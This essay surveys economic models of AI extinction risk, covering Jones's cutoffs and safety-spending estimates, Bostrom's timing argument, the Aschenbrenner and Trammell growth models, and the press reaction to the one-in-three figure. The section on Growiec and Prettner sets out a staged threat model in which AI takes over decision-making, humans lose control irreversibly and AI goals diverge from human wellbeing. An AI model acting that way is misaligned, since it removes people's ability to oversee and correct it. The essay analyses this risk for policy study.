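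Delay also has drawbacks. In Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to deploy is when the proportional improvement in safety from waiting falls to the level of the background risk. Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI growth of 30 percent. The pause improves welfare only when marginal utility falls slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause reduces risk by the larger amount. Otherwise, postponing the growth loses more welfare than the added safety provides.

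Houlden also calculated how long the best pause would be if each year of waiting cut the remaining risk by 10 or 20 percent. In the original table, the best choice in many cases was not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had found local optima instead of the best overall choice, and that pausing is best in more cases when the code is corrected. Houlden also warns that a pause would not make AI safer without investment in safety research.

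### Is extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths?

As in the roulette example, the planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the death of 10 percent of the population, though Jones notes that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. In the 2023 version, the equivalence extends to later generations. Births are proportional to population, so if a tenth of the people die, every later generation is a tenth smaller. But a real population could recover from losing a tenth of its people and could not recover from extinction. This weakens the case for trading extinction risk against ordinary deaths, the trade that produces the cutoffs of 25 to 30 percent.

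In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) changes how the planner values population. AI that doubles lifespans might also affect birth rates or create digital minds, so harsimony lets AI raise population growth directly, from 1 to 2 percent a year. That raises the risk cutoff from 30 percent in Jones's original model to 52 percent. If additional people count for less as the population grows, the cutoff falls to 36 percent in one version and 8 percent in another.

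These last two numbers are fragile. To get 36 percent, harsimony sets the starting population to 1, which shifts the utility function. That shift matters once extinction has a fixed value of zero, for the same reason that the constant ū matters in Jones's utility function, though harsimony assumes it changes nothing. The 8 percent figure comes from a version in which faster population growth barely affects the answer. Still, harsimony identifies a real problem in the original model, where fast enough population growth would justify almost any risk.

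### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today. He compares superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any extinction risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average 40, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

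Bostrom's 97 percent cutoff is far above Jones's mainly because Bostrom assumes much longer lives and, in this first calculation, does not discount future years. Discounting them at 3 percent lowers the cutoff to about 44 percent. Bostrom also allows for delay. If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3 percent discount rate. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with it.

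In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that people alive today care about more than their own years of life, and also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said that the paper presents only one element of a more complex all-things-considered view. Another reader pointed out that a failure of AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. That objection applies equally to Jones, whose models give catastrophe a value of zero. A chance of outcomes with negative value would lower both sets of cutoffs.

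### The one-in-three figure in the press

In June 2026, as Jones was about to join Anthropic, a sentence from the paper began to circulate. Miotti (2026), in the social media post *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*, quoted its claim that "with log utility it is optimal" to take a one-in-three chance of ending human existence. The gaming site PlayGround.ru linked the attention to a Financial Times article on Jones's research and reported in its headline that an Anthropic economist had called the risk of extinction "optimal". Kovalenko (2026), in *"Acceptable" 33 Percent Probability of Human Extinction*, an article for the Ukrainian magazine Focus that drew on the website Futurism, wrote that Jones considers a 33 percent chance of human extinction acceptable.

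The quotation is accurate, but Jones does not endorse that level of risk. The sentence describes one row of a table, with log utility, 10 percent growth and an invented 1 percent annual risk. With γ = 2, the same table gives an extinction risk of 4 percent, and with a 2 percent annual risk the planner never uses AI. Jones had cautioned in the SIEPR article, two years before the controversy, that the results were neither predictions nor prescriptions.

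Large extinction risks can also be justified in Jones's models without log utility. With γ at 2 or 3, a one-time extinction risk of more than 25 percent is still worth taking in the second model if AI halves the death rate. That result received less attention, although it relies on preferences Jones considers more plausible.

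## Spending on AI safety, and whether slower growth lowers the risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones treats the danger of AI as fixed, so society can only accept or refuse it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks what share of GDP society should spend on making it safer.

The model has a one-time extinction risk at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending on safety during that period lowers consumption but raises the chance of living out the rest of one's life. At the best level of spending,

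(safety spending)/(consumption) = (effectiveness of spending) × (one-time extinction risk) × (value of remaining life).

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. The rule closely resembles the one for dividing workers between consumption and safety in *Life and Growth*.

For a rough answer, Jones divides the value of a life, $10 million, by average American consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180 years. The earlier figure of 240 years used a lower figure for consumption. He sets the risk at 1 percent and effectiveness at 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Surveys offer some guide to the risk. Jones has no data for the 0.01, but he considers it plausible that spending works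 at least that well.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones came to the question through the pandemic. Covid-19 killed about 0.3 percent of Americans, and cutting back economic activity cost the country nearly 4 percent of GDP. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

Jones admits that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. It may have been too little, since Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated in 2020 that people would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44 percent. The 0.3 percent is also the toll after precautions, so the danger people were responding to was larger. And people had good reason to think that staying home would protect them, but no one knows nearly as well what a dollar of AI safety research achieves.

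### The full model

In Jones's baseline, the extinction risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Half of that is beyond the reach of any spending. The other half shrinks by 50 percent for each full year of GDP spent, so that

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent).

With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. This adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

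Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and wide ranges for the other assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly runs with a low risk and ineffective spending.

Counting future people raises the baseline share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the value of what extinction would destroy.

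These figures come from the March 2025 version. The abstract of Jones's published chapter has the same main conclusion, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In a Stanford interview by Gilson (2026), the average is still slightly above 8 percent, and about a third of the simulations still give zero.

### A problem with the baseline figure

The 15.8 percent result is hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones uses. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent is worth about $33,000 to each person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person.

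The cause appears to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but only one year when he weighs the cost against the value of life. With all ten years of cost included, the same assumptions imply that the best amount to spend on a 1 percent risk is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The best amount would also be zero in most of the simulations with risks of 0 to 2 percent.

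Corrected for a ten-year period, Jones's percentages apply to risks ten times as large as the ones he attaches to them. A 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a 10 percent risk would justify 15.8 percent. The rough estimate of 1.8 percent becomes the total for all ten years. That total is about $1,000 per person, or roughly $35 billion a year for the United States.

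In Jones's best-known rough calculation, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, or more than 5 percent of GDP a year when spread evenly over two decades. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. The best budget could be far smaller if the money removes only part of it.

### How effective is safety spending?

The answer therefore depends heavily on how effective safety spending is, which Jones assumes and nobody has measured. In his fairly pessimistic baseline, spending an entire year of US GDP, more than $30 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk.

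In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk from September 2025, Jones suggested that spending $100 billion a year on AI safety would be easy to justify. We can check this without his model. The spending comes to about $300 per American per year, or $3,000 over ten years. At $10 million per life, it is worth the money if it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Jones's baseline formula implies a fall of only about 0.01 points, so the first $100 billion a year would have to work three times as well as the formula implies. This is a guess, but it seems quite possible because the field is young and researchers may not have tried the cheapest ideas yet.

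Actual spending is much lower. In the same talk, Jones put it at "maybe a billion dollars" across all companies and other organizations, and concluded that society probably underinvests by a factor of 100. The billion-dollar figure is also a guess made in passing, but even several times that amount would be well below the $35 billion from the corrected rough calculation.

### How large is the risk?

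Estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of ten. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists several others. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01 percent, and a group of successful forecasters puts it at 0.38 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts it around 50 percent, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it above 95 percent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, including about 3 percentage points from AI. Forecasters there have little incentive to predict extinction, because they could not be rewarded for being right.

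Many of these estimates run to the end of the century, while the risk in Jones's model arrives within about a decade, so they can't be used directly in his formula. But they differ enough to change the result. With all the costs counted, optimal spending in the baseline model is zero at the forecasters' 0.38 percent and between 8 and 16 percent of GDP a year at the AI researchers' median.

### Why faster growth might be safer

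Two possible responses to the danger are spending money on safety and slowing technological progress. *Existential Risk and Growth*, in the version Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, challenges the intuition that slowing down is safer if new technology creates the danger.

Aschenbrenner takes the two sectors of *Life and Growth* and makes extinction risk depend on their total output:

annual extinction risk = constant × (consumption goods)^ε/(safety goods)^β.

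If output of consumption goods and safety goods both grow by 1 percent, the risk changes by ε − β percent. When ε is larger than β, balanced growth raises the risk, and people can reduce it only by increasing output of safety goods faster than output of consumption goods. They eventually do so if γ is high enough, as in Jones's model.

The annual risk then rises before it falls. Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous period a "time of perils", when society is advanced enough to destroy itself but does not yet spend enough on safety to prevent it. Faster growth raises the risk for a while but also ends the dangerous period sooner. If ε is too far above β, however, a catastrophe may be unavoidable even if most of society works on safety.

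Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the argument in the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, starting with a case that has no safety policy. Each level of technology in this case carries its own annual risk. For illustration, suppose society must pass through a range of levels where the risk is 0.2 percent a year. If this takes 70 years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 13 percent. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the period to 35 years and lowers the chance to about 7 percent. Stopping halfway would be worst, because society would then face the 0.2 percent annual risk forever.

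Faster progress helps only if it leads to a future in which the annual risk is close to zero. If the annual risk never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted that such a future will come, without defending the claim. They try to defend it by adding to their model a planner who can spend on safety.

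### How a richer society could become safe

In their model, the technology level A sets the most that people could consume. The planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, so consumption is C = Ax. With the exponents renamed a and b, the risk is

annual extinction risk = constant × A^a × x^b,

where b is larger than both a and 1. Better technology always adds danger if x stays the same, and giving up consumption reduces it.

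A poor society chooses x = 1, because consumption is precious and the future is worth relatively little. Its risk therefore rises with technology. Once the planner starts buying safety, the best choice balances the wellbeing lost from lower consumption against the future saved. Setting the two equal gives

annual extinction risk = C^(1−γ)/(b × value of the future).

With γ above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking. At γ = 2, the annual risk roughly halves each time consumption doubles. If a = 1 and b = 2 as well, the planner responds to an eightfold improvement in technology by cutting x by three quarters, so consumption doubles and the risk halves. Total risk over all future years is then finite, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

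At γ = 1 the numerator stays constant, and the risk falls only because the future becomes more valuable. The risk then declines roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed. This is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe, because the yearly risks still add up without limit. As in Jones's own models, a small change in γ around 1 reverses the conclusion.

Once there is a planner, faster growth helps in two further ways. It brings richer, safer conditions sooner, and if people expect a better future, they have more to lose and so buy more safety today. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the technology growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk.

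### When faster growth adds danger

The case for acceleration fails if dangerous technologies speed up and protective ones do not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Society has a chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough, but above a certain speed the danger grows too fast for the safety measures to offset, and that chance falls to zero. The case for acceleration therefore does not apply to a race to make AI systems more capable while research on controlling them continues at its old pace.

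Faster growth also doesn't lower the risk if the danger comes from developing a technology, as in Jones's roulette example. Running the same experiments sooner leaves their combined risk unchanged, while abandoning them would reduce it. If hurrying makes each experiment riskier, faster progress raises the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration helps under a wider range of conditions when a planner responds to the danger, but whether it helps overall remains ambiguous.

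Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, models the related choice of whether to speed up science that could also help terrorists engineer viruses. The answer depends on which forecasts one believes. In a large forecasting tournament, subject experts' predictions implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as those of generalists with good forecasting records. With the experts' figures, faster science isn't worth the risk in one version of Clancy's model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current wellbeing, a threshold that becomes vastly higher with the generalists' figures. Clancy also considers the possibility that AI will eventually supply defenses against engineered viruses, on a schedule that academic biology doesn't affect. Faster biology could then bring the weapons sooner without bringing the defenses sooner.

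### If humans lose the ability to respond

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on society being able to keep buying more safety as it gets richer. Growiec and Prettner consider AI that could take this ability away. They argue that explosive growth, perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year, requires machines to make the important decisions, because human managers and officials would be too slow. Growth that fast would therefore come with a loss of human control, which they expect to be irreversible.

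They split the probability of catastrophe into stages. AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work has to arrive, and it has to take over. Then either its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start, or they fit at first but AI fails to correct them when circumstances change. If each of these four probabilities is 50 percent, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19 percent. The later failure matters for the debate about growth because it could result from harmful side effects that build up as the economy expands. Jones's models don't include this kind of failure, since in *The AI Dilemma* the danger ends when AI use stops or after a single gamble.

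Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might refuse to develop such AI if some risk remained. The planner would drop that refusal only if utility were unbounded, and would still pay heavily for safety. Their probabilities for the separate stages are illustrative, but their disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner depends on whether people can still change course after they become rich, not on the exact numbers.

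### Who would pay for safety?

All of these models have a planner who counts everyone's losses, but an AI company doesn't count them all. If it skimps on safety to be first, it keeps the profit while the whole world shares the risk. If the decision-maker in the example above (γ = 2, a = 1, b = 2) counted only a tenth of the loss from extinction, it would accept four to five times as much annual risk at the same level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough, and competition between companies is an obvious way for policy to fail.

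Jones compares the race among AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma. The head of each company may want everyone to slow down. But stopping alone does little for safety if the others will race regardless, and each leader can believe that their own company is more careful than its rivals. In the 2025 talk, Jones proposed a tax on the specialized chips that companies use to train AI, with the revenue going to safety research. He said a 10 percent tax would probably do nothing, because buyers already pay so much for the chips, and suggested a "10X tax" instead. Such a tax would slow AI development as well as fund research, but Jones concedes that it would also delay cures for diseases.

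Jones answered the objection that China would race ahead by saying that China doesn't want to kill everyone either. He thinks the two governments could tax their own chips and allow outside inspections, much as countries have done with nuclear weapons. The proposal is appealing partly because inspectors may find chips easier to count than safety research. Jones did not model the tax, so its best level and its effect on the risk are unknown.

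Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026) adds a reason to expect the danger before most of the benefits. Production depends on many tasks, and the ones AI cannot do, which Jones calls weak links, limit how much the others can add to output. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor, cites another example from the article, in which GDP rises by just 19 percent when AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

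Weak links have the opposite effect on harm, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. Jones gives the example of someone using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In slides for a Stanford reunion, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) repeated the case for spending $100 billion a year on safety and warned that the harms could come quickly while the large benefits arrive slowly. That order is a problem for the argument that growth brings safety, because if AI becomes dangerous before it makes people much richer, society will face the risk when it is willing to pay little more for protection than it is today.
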